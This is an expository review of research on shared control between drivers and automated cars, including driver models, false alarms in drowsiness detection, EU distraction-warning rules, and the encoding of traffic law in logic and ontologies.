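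The evidence on safety is more mixed. The gradual guardian had fewer failures than the last-resort one, but the difference could be due to chance. It also didn't significantly reduce collisions with the Mazda, even compared with no help at all. Oh and colleagues suggest that unaided drivers who overtook too fast often slid off the track, which may have reduced their collisions. A deeper problem, which they acknowledge, is that they trained the network to treat the other car as part of the environment. If they had trained it to expect an opponent who was trying to cause a crash, it would never have let anyone overtake.

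Unlike a track edge, other drivers move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway. Its driver can do nothing to guarantee that the surrounding cars won't hit it, and the only sure way to avoid that risk is to stay off the road. Every envelope therefore relies on other people behaving more or less reasonably, and it protects least well when they do not.

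The last five minutes of the experiment give some evidence on whether a guardian keeps drivers in practice. Drivers who had never had help kept getting faster, while both assisted groups slowed down once the help was gone and ended up slightly behind. The differences were not statistically significant, and driving a fast lap is not the same as driving safely. Still, the result is the opposite of what a supporter of guardians would hope for, and drivers whom the car always corrects may never learn where the safety limits are.

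Oh and colleagues also concede that their guardian deals only with immediate threats. This can be a problem, as in one of Nguyen and colleagues' simulated scenarios, where a driver meets a closed motorway lane and stops in it. Stopping avoids a collision, so a guardian would not intervene, but the driver must then merge into fast traffic from a standstill. Oh and colleagues propose adding a coach that gives cues before the guardian has to act.

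There is less evidence from more ordinary driving. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) tested a minimal-intervention controller on a lane change recorded on Interstate 80. Without the controller, the car kept braking slightly and speeding up again as it adjusted its gap to the car behind. In a separate comparison, shared control kept the driver involved but was slightly less stable than full automation. The driver in that comparison was a mathematical model, so it could not test whether sharing control would annoy a real driver.

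### Too late, or for no reason

Waiting until the last moment leaves the car with few options, but sometimes the designer has no choice. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) tested shared control on a closed road in poor visibility, where an obstacle appeared suddenly with its edge 15 metres from the car. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in just over a second. Shared control still produced a smoother swerve than the human alone, without turning too far and having to correct. This is encouraging for steering assistance, but it is one staged scenario on an otherwise empty road.

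Acting early has the opposite weakness, because the car may be wrong about the danger. Suppose it brakes to a halt on the motorway for a shadow. Under the RSS formula, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need a gap of 99 metres, but at a two-second distance has only 50, so the intervention itself creates an emergency.

Even a low error rate would affect many people. If, for illustration, one in a hundred of the interventions that BMW counted in a month were needless, that manufacturer's cars alone would have intervened needlessly about 2,400 times.

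The best argument for stepping in gradually is that a small correction does less damage when it is mistaken. An unnecessary nudge of the wheel is irritating, but unnecessary full braking can cause a crash. The argument holds only up to a point, because a car that acts sooner relies on a longer prediction and will probably be wrong more often. A designer can make the car wait for better evidence, but at 90 km/h it travels 12.5 metres in every half-second of waiting.

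A faulty sensor is worse because the error can repeat. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software had fixed authority and received false sensor data. The software repeatedly intervened when it should not have, with catastrophic results.

Uzun and Yildiz argue that smarter arbitration can fail in a similar way. Many systems set the level of assistance by measuring something about the person, such as workload. But bad assistance changes how the aircraft flies, which changes the pilot's workload and so the amount of assistance the system allows. A fault in the assistance therefore shifts the limit that is supposed to contain it.

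The remedy is to simulate what the pilot would be doing without assistance, alongside the real flight. The system takes its workload limits from that simulation and keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated flight. In computer tests with a simulated pilot, an F-16 model and four kinds of severely faulty assistance, the limits stopped drifting.

The idea could be used in cars, but without the same guarantee. Uzun and Yildiz's method always has a safe option because it can always switch the assistance off. This works because they assume a well-trained pilot who can fly the aircraft alone. A guardian system for cars can't rely on that assumption, since the driver may be asleep.

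## Letting a model of the driver decide who is in control

If a car could detect that its driver was falling asleep, it could take over more of the steering and braking, while leaving an alert driver alone. The car would then divide control according to a running estimate of what the driver and the automation can each do.

The case for adapting authority in this way is that neither the driver nor the AI is always better. In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) argue that both make mistakes, depending on the driving context. They note in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) that an automated system is better suited to parallel parking than most drivers are. But ice on a camera or a sticker on a stop sign can make a system perform worse than an ordinary driver.

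Suppose that the driver and the automation each fail in 10% of difficult situations, independently of each other. Both fail in only 1%, so always choosing the right one would cut the failure rate to 1%. Choosing at random would leave it at 10%. Choosing correctly in 80% of the situations where only one would fail would reduce it to 4.6%. The benefit depends on how well the car can predict the driver's failures and its own. It also shrinks if both tend to fail together, as they might in fog.

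### State and traits

A driver's state can change within seconds, so a car has to infer it from current observations. It can use its own movements as well as the driver's eyes and head. A preparatory report for the European Commission associates distraction with frequent lane deviations, abrupt steering and slow reactions when other vehicles brake.

Traits, such as a tendency to be inattentive or to welcome help, may last for months but take longer to infer. Most trips reveal little about how drivers differ, according to *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues, 2022). A single hard stop might mean the driver is impatient or that a child ran into the road. The paper's software therefore pools several 20-second stretches of driving by the same person before estimating that person's traits.

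Confusing a driver's remembered preferences with their current state can be dangerous. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review of how AI agents in cars might interact with drivers, Feng (2026) warns that a remembered preference for assertive driving does not establish that the driver is paying attention now. A driver may also look at the road without understanding the scene, or understand it without being ready to steer. Feng therefore treats the driver's first movement of the wheel as an incomplete measure of readiness.

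### A manager that chooses the driver

Fuchs and his co-authors apply adaptive authority to traded control. A separate program, which they call the manager, chooses whether the human or the automation drives. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying choices in simulation and receiving a score for the results. The manager does not teach either driver and has no access to their reasoning.

In the 2023 version, the manager chose a driver after every action. That was practical in a grid world, where simulated agents moved one to three squares at a time, but in a car it could mean constant handovers. In the 2024 version, the manager waits until the current driver breaks a constraint by going too fast, getting too close to another vehicle or crashing. After a violation other than a crash, the manager chooses who drives next, and may keep the same driver. The chosen driver stays in control until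 the next violation or the end of the trip.

The manager therefore doesn't need to predict every movement of the car. It needs only the chance that each driver, starting from the present situation, will next end up in each of the situations where the manager acts or the trip ends. The value of the best choice in situation s is

V(s) = max over d of Σ b_d(s, s′) [R + γV(s′)],

where d is the driver, b_d(s, s′) is the chance that s′ comes next if d drives, R is the reward, and γ sets how much later results count.

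Suppose that reaching the destination has a value of 1, another violation 0.5 and a crash −1. From here, the human would arrive without further trouble 60% of the time, commit another violation 30% of the time and crash 10% of the time. The automation's chances are 75%, 5% and 20%. The expected value is 0.65 with the human in control and 0.575 with the automation, so the manager picks the human, even though the automation is more likely to arrive without further trouble.

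The score for a whole trip is

R = 1 (if the car arrives) − tanh(δ Σ ρc).

For each kind of violation, ρ is its relative frequency and c its cost, which is 5 for speed, 20 for proximity and 75 for a collision. The tanh function keeps the total penalty below 1, and δ controls how quickly the penalty grows. Fuchs and colleagues give δ as 300, but then speeding with a frequency of just 1% would produce a penalty of tanh(15), or practically 1. That is the same as for a collision, so the different costs would hardly matter. Dividing by 300 would produce sensible differences, so the printed formula may contain a mistake.

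### Two bad drivers at a junction

The simulated car had to turn left, turn right or go straight on at a junction without traffic lights. Two other cars were crossing, and they avoided the team's car only if they were following it. The team's car followed a fixed path, so its drivers only chose, every tenth of a second, whether to accelerate, brake or do neither.

The "human" and the automated driver were both rule-following programs that differed only in which vehicles they failed to detect. At night, the human's chance of detecting a car outside the headlights fell exponentially with distance. A distracted human missed every other vehicle. In some tests, the automated driver tended to miss cars of a particular colour, to simulate faulty image recognition.

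When one driver saw everything within range and the other had impaired vision, the manager learned to rely on the better one. With a completely distracted human, its success rate matched that of the automated driver alone, which is sensible but means the manager gave no advantage in that case.

The manager had more to do when a human driving at night was paired with a colour-blind automated driver. The table shows the largest improvements in the share of trips completed without a crash.

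| Manager compared with | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two drivers alone | Over 54% higher | Over 175% higher |
| Random choice at each violation | Over 110% higher | 187% higher |

The paper's abstract describes the 187% as an improvement over the best solo driver, but the detailed results give it as the improvement over random choice. Both the 187% and the 175% figures also depend on very low baselines. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, a 175% improvement over the better driver means that driver alone completed fewer than 37% of left turns. The experiment shows that a manager can combine two drivers with different blind spots, though both drove far too badly to be allowed on the road.

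The simulated human driver sometimes did worse when its night vision improved. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the driver noticed the wrong car and gave way to it, which changed the timing of the crossing. A manager that learns from such a driver may be learning quirks of the simulation.

Waiting for a violation can also make the handover too late. The simulated cars could travel at 9.5 m/s and brake at 1.8 m/s², so stopping from top speed took 25 metres. The drivers' minimum safe distance was 10 metres, and the manager used similar limits. A driver who took over at that distance might have been able to dodge a crossing car, but not to stop for one directly ahead. The published setup also includes no handover delay, but a real driver who had been looking elsewhere would need time to work out what was happening.

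A follow-up, *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024), compared the manager's choices with the best possible ones. Most scores were perfect or close to it for both route length and number of interventions. But the test again used a grid world, this time with no other traffic. The learning method works when the drivers are predictable and nothing else moves, but these results don't show whether it works with people.

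### Sorting drivers into types

The manager learns about its two drivers from scratch. A carmaker could save time by learning about many drivers first and then working out which of them a new customer resembles.

DeCastro and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute invented four drivers named after characters in *The Simpsons*. Lisa and Marge are usually attentive, while Bart and Homer are usually distracted. Marge and Homer are cautious and respond to alerts, but Lisa and Bart mostly ignore them. Each drives on a simulated motorway with merging traffic. A distracted driver repeats their last action, and a cautious one perceives other cars as larger than they are.

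A neural network reduced each driver's record to two numbers, with the aim of placing similar drivers close together. It did this poorly without labels, but much better after the researchers labelled a fifth of the data with the driver's type or attitude towards assistance. Data from real drivers doesn't include such labels, although a carmaker could ask some drivers what assistance they prefer.

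The researchers then trained a separate system for each driver to decide when to alert that driver. They compared these systems with one trained for an average driver and with no alerts. The table shows the penalty scores converted into the number of time steps per trip that the driver was distracted.

| Driver | Personal alerts | Average alerts | No alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 8.5 | 18.1 | 19.2 |
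| Marge | 8.0 | 4.5 | 17.6 |
| Bart | 12.3 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Homer | 11.7 | 16.2 | 77.0 |
| Mean | 10.1 | 28.3 | 47.1 |

Almost all of the average advantage of personal alerts comes from Lisa and Bart, the two drivers who ignore alerts, so the means are weaker evidence than they look. Bart's numbers are particularly hard to explain. At each step, he has an 80% chance of becoming distracted if he is attentive and a 20% chance of recovering if he is distracted. An accepted alert changes each chance by one percentage point. With these settings, even constant alerts could only reduce his distracted time from 80% to 79%, but the table shows it falling by more than four-fifths. Shorter trips don't seem to explain the drop, because his speed score, which builds up step by step, gives no sign of them.

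Marge and Homer, who do respond to alerts, averaged 9.9 distracted steps with personal alerts and 10.4 with alerts from the average system. Marge did better with the average system. Both drove faster with personal alerts, so personalising may have helped somewhat, but much less than it appears from the means.

DeCastro and colleagues also showed clips of the simulated driving to 500 people, and the clips broadly matched what people expected distracted and cautious driving to look like. This gives the simulated behaviour some support, but the survey didn't test whether real drivers respond to alerts as Marge or Bart does.

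In *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving*, Zhao and Zhu (2024) use a driver model to choose the car's movements as well. They describe driving as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other responds. The car commits first because it can calculate faster. It predicts how the driver would respond to each plan and chooses the plan with the best expected result.

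The driver in this model usually picks the better action but sometimes makes a mistake. The chance of choosing action i is

P(i) = exp(λU_i) / Σ exp(λU_k),

where U_i is how much the driver values action i, the sum covers all the available actions, and λ is how reliably the driver picks the best one. Zhao and Zhu set λ to 10. Between two actions, the driver would then choose one worth 0.1 more 73% of the time, and one worth 0.5 more over 99% of the time.

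The car first learns a general model from five invented types of driver, who differ in how much they mind obstacles, turning and distance from the destination. It then adapts the model to one driver using ten records of that driver's choices. This method, called meta-learning, gives the car a starting point that it can adjust quickly.

With the adapted models, the car reached its destination with all five types of driver. A cautious driver alone got stuck behind an obstacle, and help based on the general model didn't get that driver to the destination either. When a driver made a wrong move, the car with the adapted model usually recovered with a delay of one step. However, the simulated road was a grid of three lanes and ten positions, and even cautious drivers rarely need a computer's help to get around an obstacle on a real road.

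The car also adopts the driver's estimated values as its own goals, so a more accurate model of a reckless driver would make the car better at driving recklessly. When the simulated driver was aggressive, the car helped them squeeze between two obstacles that the other driver types steered around.

Both studies tested their driver models on simulated drivers built from the same assumptions as the models. A real person may not fit any of the types, or may fit different types at different times of day.

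### Adding up what driver and car can do

In *DEV*, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) propose changing the level of automation during a trip according to the driver, the environment and the vehicle. They score each from 0 to 1. Driver involvement is the share of the driver's mental and physical resources available for driving. Environment complexity is the share of the driver's resources that the current situation demands. Vehicle engagement is how much of the driving the available automation can do, where only a car that can drive itself anywhere scores 1.

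Subtracting the driver and vehicle scores from 1 gives two deficits. For a given environment, the cumulative deficit is

CD = vehicle deficit + driver deficit − 1.

A negative result means the driver and car have capacity to spare, and a positive one means they cannot cover the whole task between them. Suppose the driver scores 0.7 and the car 0.5. The cumulative deficit is 0.5 + 0.3 − 1, or −0.2. If the driver becomes drowsy and their score drops to 0.3, the deficit rises to +0.2. Halin and colleagues want the car to act before the deficit reaches zero, for example by making a safety stop.

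Under the formula, a car should take on more of the driving as the driver becomes less able to drive, and stop if it can't. But adding the scores assumes that driver and car are good at different things. If both can steer and hold a speed but neither notices a cyclist, each might score 0.5, and the total of 1 would wrongly imply that together they could just manage the whole task. Halin and colleagues say that the sum assumes perfect cooperation, which is hard to expect from a driver who is falling asleep.

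They have not tested the framework or settled how to calculate the scores. Counting objects would not measure complexity well, since one pedestrian approaching a crossing may demand more attention than a group chatting on the pavement. More automation could also make the driver less involved, which would increase the deficit the car was trying to reduce. Uzun and Yildiz described the same kind of loop in aircraft.

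The framework suggests a better definition of attention. Under a theory called Minimum Required Attention, drivers are attentive if they take in enough information for the present task, even if they are drowsy or doing something else. A driver might still be attentive after a long look at the dashboard on an empty straight road, but even a short look could be too much on a busy street. To apply this test, a car would have to assess the road as well as the driver's face.

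### The driver model in EU law

European law uses a much simpler test. New cars must have an advanced driver distraction warning system, which checks where the driver is looking and for how long. The system concentrates on the eyes because, according to a preparatory report for the European Commission, activities that take them off the road, such as texting, appear to be the most dangerous distractions.

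The system warns a driver who looks for too long at an area that Captain Compliance's *ADDW Systems Explained* describes as the dashboard, centre console and gear shift. Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitoring technology, gives the time limits in *Understanding Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*.

| Speed | Warning must start after, at most | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
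| 20 km/h up to 50 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 to 83 metres |
| 50 km/h and above | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres at 50 km/h, 88 metres at 90 km/h |

The distraction warning required by the EU must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it may grow stronger until the driver looks up. The requirement applied first to new models and, according to Smart Eye's *The 4 Key Things Everyone Should Know about the New ADDW Regulation* (2024), extends to every new vehicle on the European market by July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), the UN's vehicle forum has adopted a regulation based on the EU's.

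This is a model of the driver with two inputs, gaze and speed, and one output, a warning. It estimates the driver's state but ignores the driver's traits. It also treats all roads alike, so at 60 km/h the same limit applies on an empty road and beside a school. Its simplicity is an advantage for a legal requirement, because an inspector can check whether the alarm sounds in time without anyone having to agree on what attention is.

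The limits don't guarantee that a warning comes early enough. If the tired driver 100 metres behind the cyclist looked down at the console, the car would be 32 metres from the cyclist after 3.5 seconds, which is past UNECE's threshold for an imminent collision. A drowsy driver who kept facing the road would get no distraction warning. Drowsiness needs a different detector, and it is harder to detect because sleepy people don't look in any single direction.

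### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be right most of the time and still give mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose drivers are drowsy for 2% of their driving time. A detector flags 90% of drowsy minutes (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 95% of alert minutes (its specificity). Over 1,000 minutes of driving, it would flag 18 of the 20 drowsy minutes and 49 of the 980 alert minutes, so about 73% of its alarms would be false.

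| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Alert | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are right. The driver would get about three false alarms an hour. If the car took over the steering at every alarm, it would do so nearly three times as often when the driver was alert as when the driver was drowsy.

Raising the sensitivity to 99% would increase the share of correct alarms only to 29%, while raising the specificity to 99% instead would increase it to 65%. The most important figure for a detector that can take away control is therefore how often it wrongly classifies alert drivers as drowsy. Overall accuracy can hide this, because a program that never raised an alarm would be correct 98% of the time.

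An average can also hide differences between drivers. Suppose the camera reads some drivers' eyes less well, perhaps because they wear glasses, and its specificity for them is 85%. They would get 147 false alarms in those 1,000 minutes instead of 49, and only 11% of their alarms would be correct. A carmaker could report good overall results while the system was nearly useless for these drivers. If the system also used these readings to decide who controls the car, it would wrongly take control from them more often than from other drivers.

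The share of correct alarms also rises when drowsiness is more common. If drivers on a motorway at 3 a.m. are drowsy 10% of the time, two out of three alarms from the original detector are correct. Time of day and hours at the wheel are therefore worth including in the model, even though neither measures the driver's state directly.

### Milder responses, more sensors and questions

Designers can make the response fit the certainty. If p is the chance that an alarm is right, acting on it is worthwhile when

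p × benefit if right > (1 − p) × harm if wrong.

At 27%, the benefit has to be at least 2.7 times the harm. A quiet chime could easily meet that condition, since it does little harm to an alert driver and might wake a drowsy one. Taking over the steering probably would not, unless the car was also leaving the road. A system could begin with a chime and take stronger measures as evidence accumulated. But the harm from chimes adds up, because a driver who has heard three false alarms in an hour is likely to ignore the fourth or try to turn them off.

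A second sensor can remove many false alarms. Suppose the car has two detectors with the accuracy given above, one monitoring the eyes and one the steering, and raises an alarm only when both agree. If their errors are independent, 87% of alarms are correct, but the car misses 19% of drowsy minutes instead of 10%.

The two detectors' errors may not be independent, however. An alert driver looking for a street name may both have unusual eye movements and wander in the lane. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 40% of the joint alarms are correct. Two cameras pointed at the same face would probably do worse than a camera and a steering sensor.

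The car could also ask the driver. Feng describes a Level 3 car that approaches unfamiliar roadworks while the driver is watching a film, and asks the driver to pause the film and look ahead. The driver glances at the road and says they are ready, but they may just be doing as they were told, without having understood the situation. The car then has to decide whether to hand over control, and the worst error would be to hand over because it wrongly judged the driver ready.

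Asking the driver also changes what a glance shows. A driver who looks at a blocked lane unprompted has probably noticed it, but one who looks because of a prompt from the car may only be following an instruction. A detector trained on unprompted glances could still report correctly where the driver is looking but become less reliable for judging what the driver understands. Feng suggests asking a question that requires understanding, such as which lane is open, though that takes longer and uses attention the driver may need for the road.

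Under Feng's test, a question is worth asking only if it helps the driving decision enough to justify the attention and time it takes. The car also needs a plan for when the answer is unclear or never comes, and it has to keep driving safely in the meantime. Feng cites some evidence that conversation affects tired drivers. In a test-track study by Cockram and colleagues, talking to an AI changed how sleepy people felt and how engaged they looked, but whether this made them better at taking over is unresolved. Feng proposes testing this with experiments that vary the prompts at random and include silence as an option. Otherwise, prompts could appear to work because the car had used them in easier situations.

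When the driver is 100 metres behind the cyclist, even a short exchange would take too long. If the question and answer took three seconds, the car would be 42 metres from the cyclist, with a fifth of a second left before the collision counted as imminent. The car should have asked several kilometres earlier, when the driver was tired but the road was clear and an ambiguous answer would have done no harm.

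## Writing down what the car is allowed to do

Even with an accurate model of its driver, a car needs separate limits on what it may do. A car that adopts its driver's values, as Zhao and Zhu's does, will also break the law if the driver is inclined to, unless something else forbids it. One way to prevent this is to write the law into the car's software as explicit rules. An engineer can read such a rule and see why the car rejected a manoeuvre, which is hard to do with a neural network. A lawyer can trace the rule to a paragraph of the traffic code and dispute whether it was translated correctly. The software can also check a planned manoeuvre against the rules before the car begins it.

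Manufacturers have legal reasons to want this. UNECE already requires the manoeuvres that a Level 2 system initiates to follow national traffic rules. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) points out that EU type approval at Level 3 and above depends on compliance with local traffic rules, and that this affects the manufacturer's liability for design defects. A record of which law led to which behaviour could help a manufacturer defend a design or an injured person challenge it.

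### A small ontology for the tired driver

A program cannot apply a rule about solid lines without a definition of a solid line. An ontology supplies such definitions, and a reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, combines them with facts about the present scene. The table gives a minimal ontology for the tired driver, who is behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line.

| Part | Content |
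|---|---|
| Classes | Manoeuvre; Marking; SolidLine, a kind of Marking; SolidCentreLine, a kind of SolidLine |
| Relation | A manoeuvre *crosses* a marking |
| Facts | Line 1 is a SolidCentreLine. Overtake 1 and Follow 1 are manoeuvres. Overtake 1 crosses Line 1. |
| Rule | If a manoeuvre crosses a SolidLine, it is prohibited. |

Line 1 is a SolidCentreLine, and every SolidCentreLine is a SolidLine, so the reasoner automatically infers that Line 1 is a SolidLine. Overtake 1 crosses that line, so the rule applies and the reasoner then infers that overtaking is prohibited.

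The reasoner draws no conclusion about Follow 1, which means slowing down and staying behind the cyclist. How the car should treat the missing conclusion depends on the programming language. In the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a missing statement is unknown. In Prolog, a logic programming language, anything the program cannot prove counts as false, so Follow 1 is not prohibited. The difference is harmless here, but it matters a great deal when the missing fact is an oncoming lorry, because in Prolog the lorry would count as absent.

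Published ontologies define far more terms. In *Ontology of autonomous driving based on the SAE J3016 standard*, Trypuz, Kulicki and Sopek turned SAE's definitions into a machine-readable vocabulary. They found that the standard lacks some distinctions, such as the one between a role and the person who holds it. In their ontology, a role depends on circumstances, while a disposition, such as a system's ability to steer, depends on physical make-up. A fault can remove a system's ability to steer, but the inattentive driver in SAE's cruise-control example keeps the role of driver. A program can therefore store "is the driver" and "is fit to drive" as separate facts, and mark only the first as true for the tired driver.

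This ontology covers vehicles, driving tasks, roles and levels of automation. It can describe the tired driver's situation but does not include the traffic rules that would determine whether the car may overtake. Trypuz and colleagues also mention an earlier set of ontologies for driver assistance, with one each for the car and its equipment, the car's actions, and roads and junctions.

### Duties, permissions and exceptions

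Ordinary logic deals with what is true. Traffic law also needs deontic logic, which deals with what is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) explains it with a car at a red light. A moment later, the car could still be waiting, could have driven off after the light turned green, or could be driving through on red. In this example, the law accepts only the first two. Something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable situation, permitted if it is true in at least one, and prohibited if it is true in none. Moving is therefore permitted, because the car moves in one acceptable situation, but moving on red is prohibited.

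Exceptions need another addition. If "never cross a solid line" is strictly true, then "you may cross it to pass a broken-down vehicle" contradicts it. Defeasible logic treats the first rule as a default, which holds unless an exception defeats it. Suppose a traffic code contains two rules:

1. A car must not cross a solid line.
2. A car may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down vehicle if the oncoming lane is clear.

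The second rule takes priority wherever both apply. The car may cross when it is behind a broken-down van on an empty road. If a lorry then appears, the exception no longer applies and the car must not cross. A new fact can therefore cancel an earlier conclusion, which is impossible in ordinary logic. The cyclist ahead of the tired driver is moving, so only the first rule applies and the car must stay behind.

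Bhuiyan and others built a compliance checker that combines defeasible and deontic logic, and applied it to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. In *Enhancing Transparency and Compliance in Automated Decision-Making*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke consider such checkers transparent and predictable, but not ready for use in a moving car in complex traffic, where a program has to understand the scene and handle a vast number of rules and facts.

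### Rules about time and rules in order of importance

Some duties cover a stretch of time. Suppose a car that crosses the centre line to overtake must be back in its lane within eight seconds. A snapshot of the car in the oncoming lane cannot show whether it is complying. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually", so that a programmer can write

always (over the line → back in lane within 8 seconds).

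Software that monitors the car as it drives could report a breach of this rule only after the eight seconds had passed, whereas software that checks the planned path could reject a ten-second overtake before it began.

Several research groups have translated parts of the German traffic regulations directly into temporal and other formal logics. Salem and colleagues object that traffic law is deliberately vague, so a translator has to add numbers and assumptions, which the formula does not mark as additions. A reader who finds "8 seconds" in the formula cannot tell whether it came from a statute, a court or an engineer's guess.

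Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. Censi and others proposed *rulebooks*, which rank the rules and measure how badly each plan would break them. The rules can be legal, ethical or cultural. Suppose the rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of space, stay off solid lines and avoid delay. The table gives invented figures for the tired driver's car.

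| Plan | Collision | Space missing | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and follow | No | 0 m | 0 m | 20 s |
| Cross the line to pass | No | 0 m | 0.8 m | 0 s |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | 0.8 m | 0 m | 0 s |

Reading from the left, we rule out squeezing past first because it leaves too little space, and then crossing because of the line. The car therefore follows the cyclist, despite the delay. If the car were already too close to brake in time, following would cause a collision, and crossing the line would be the best plan, provided that nobody was coming the other way.

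The order of the rules can decide how close the car comes to the cyclist. If the solid line ranked above the cyclist's space, the car that could not brake would pass just 70 centimetres from the cyclist. A later version of rulebooks changes the order to suit the situation. Salem and colleagues point out that the designers still have to make assumptions about which order suits which situation, and should record them.

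### One paragraph of German law

Salem and colleagues designed a method, Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, to keep such assumptions visible. Engineers and lawyers use it while designing a car with Level 3 automation or above, so it does not run in the car. They choose the legal sources, work out what the law requires in a particular scene, and record every assumption. They then write this as an ontology with rules. A reasoner checks the rules for contradictions, and experts judge whether the resulting behaviour is right.

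The worked example concerns section 26 of the German road traffic regulations, under which drivers must give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a pedestrian crossing. The law does not define a foreseeable intention, so the team assumed that anyone near the crossing had one. The main rules form a chain:

1. If the crossing's stripes are in the zone ahead, the car has detected them.
2. If the car has detected the stripes and the blue sign, and is near them, there is a valid crossing.
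3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the car must keep its lane and stop.

The team tried the rules on two scenes they had modelled by hand. In the first, a pedestrian was about to step onto the crossing, and the reasoner correctly concluded that the car must stop. In the second, the pedestrian was walking across the road between the car and the crossing. The reasoner did not classify this pedestrian as near the crossing, so it had the car continue at its desired speed, and the car hit the pedestrian.

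The rules did not contradict one another, so a consistency check could not reveal the problem. The mistake arose in translating the legal analysis into the program. In the legal analysis, the pedestrian counted as near the crossing in both scenes. But the program divided the area around the car into a grid of 12 zones and had no distance in metres for "near". On that grid, only the pedestrian in the first scene counted as near.

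The team repaired the rule by removing the condition about location. German courts have sometimes allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings, so the broader rule is legally defensible. But the car now stops for every pedestrian standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people who are only chatting. Salem and colleagues suggest next adding a condition about the pedestrian's posture, which would mean defining what a person about to cross looks like.

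The example is good evidence for writing assumptions down, because the team could find the faulty one and change it. It also suggests that covering a whole traffic code would take a lot of work, since one paragraph and two scenes already required a fix that is still incomplete. Salem and colleagues have not tested whether the method scales up. They do not claim that it guarantees compliance, and they note that legal scholars do not generally accept the formalisation of law.

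### Using a language model to find the facts

Modelling every traffic scene by hand is impossible, so Wang and colleagues used language models to find the facts and a Prolog reasoner to make the decision. Two language-model agents discuss the scene and propose an action, such as overtaking. Another searches for the relevant rules, and others write database queries to retrieve the missing facts from an ontology. The reasoner then accepts or rejects the action, and its decision can make the agents reconsider.

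The team worked with legal experts to formalise 25 German rules. Each rule specifies where, when and to whom it applies, its exceptions, and what it requires or forbids. The program checks for exceptions first, so a blocked lane, for example, can lift the ban on crossing a solid line.

The 2025 test used 60 computer-generated scenes in which a broken-down vehicle stood on a two-lane road. Depending on the scene, the lawful response was to overtake, pass within the lane, make a U-turn or wait. The system also had to get details such as the speed limit right. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language models the applicable rules in plain English, with four worked examples. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers that it found.

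| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 76.1% | 84.2% |
| Language model with ontology and reasoner | 84.9% | 94.7% |

The weaker model with the reasoner did about as well as the stronger model without it. The law often requires a car to wait only by prohibiting everything else, and the researchers suggest that the language models working alone missed this. On overtaking, though, the full system did no better than the language model alone, mainly because its agents wrote faulty queries. The language model alone tended to choose overtaking anyway, which would have improved its score in the scenes where overtaking was correct.

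These results support dividing the work between a language model and a reasoner, but the test left out much of the difficulty. Both systems received the applicable rules and tidy text records of the scenes, so neither had to search a full traffic code or interpret camera images. Both language models are now old, and a newer one might close the gap without a reasoner. Even at 94.7%, an exact reasoner depends on a language model that sometimes retrieves the wrong facts.

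### Learning a rule from drivers who obey it

Another way to avoid writing every rule by hand is to learn from law-abiding drivers. Sulc represents permission as a number from 0 to 1, which a neural network can learn. Suppose the network rates driving through a red light as 0.6 permitted. The rule "do not move on red" is then satisfied only to about 0.4. Training the network to satisfy that rule lowers the permission, which fell to 0.03 in Sulc's demonstration.

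The larger experiment simulated a pedestrian crossing with traffic lights. Drivers were allowed to enter the crossing only on green, with no emergency vehicle present and no pedestrian closer than 3 metres, and they were not allowed to stop on it. The network was not given this norm, but learned from 300 simulated drivers who always complied with it. Pedestrians in these examples crossed only when drivers had a red light, so no example included a driver with a green light and somebody in the way. About 81 of the 216 possible situations never came up.

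Sulc added one written rule, that a car must never be on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it, and a logical requirement that at least one move must always be permitted. Each of the test's five runs used 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the rule.

| Method | Violations caught: pedestrian on crossing | Violations caught: pedestrian 1–2 m away | Lawful waits wrongly flagged | Lawful drivers wrongly flagged |
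|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only moves seen in the examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Network, examples only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Network, with the written rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Network, with the rule and the logical requirement | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

The network trained only on examples let cars drive at pedestrians, because a green light in those examples had always meant that a car could enter. Filtering its decisions through the written rule stopped that but left the car with no permitted move, since no driver in the examples had waited on green. The full method inferred that a car must be allowed to wait if it may not enter. It also extended the rule slightly and caught some drivers who entered with a pedestrian 1 or 2 metres away, though the share it caught varied widely between runs.

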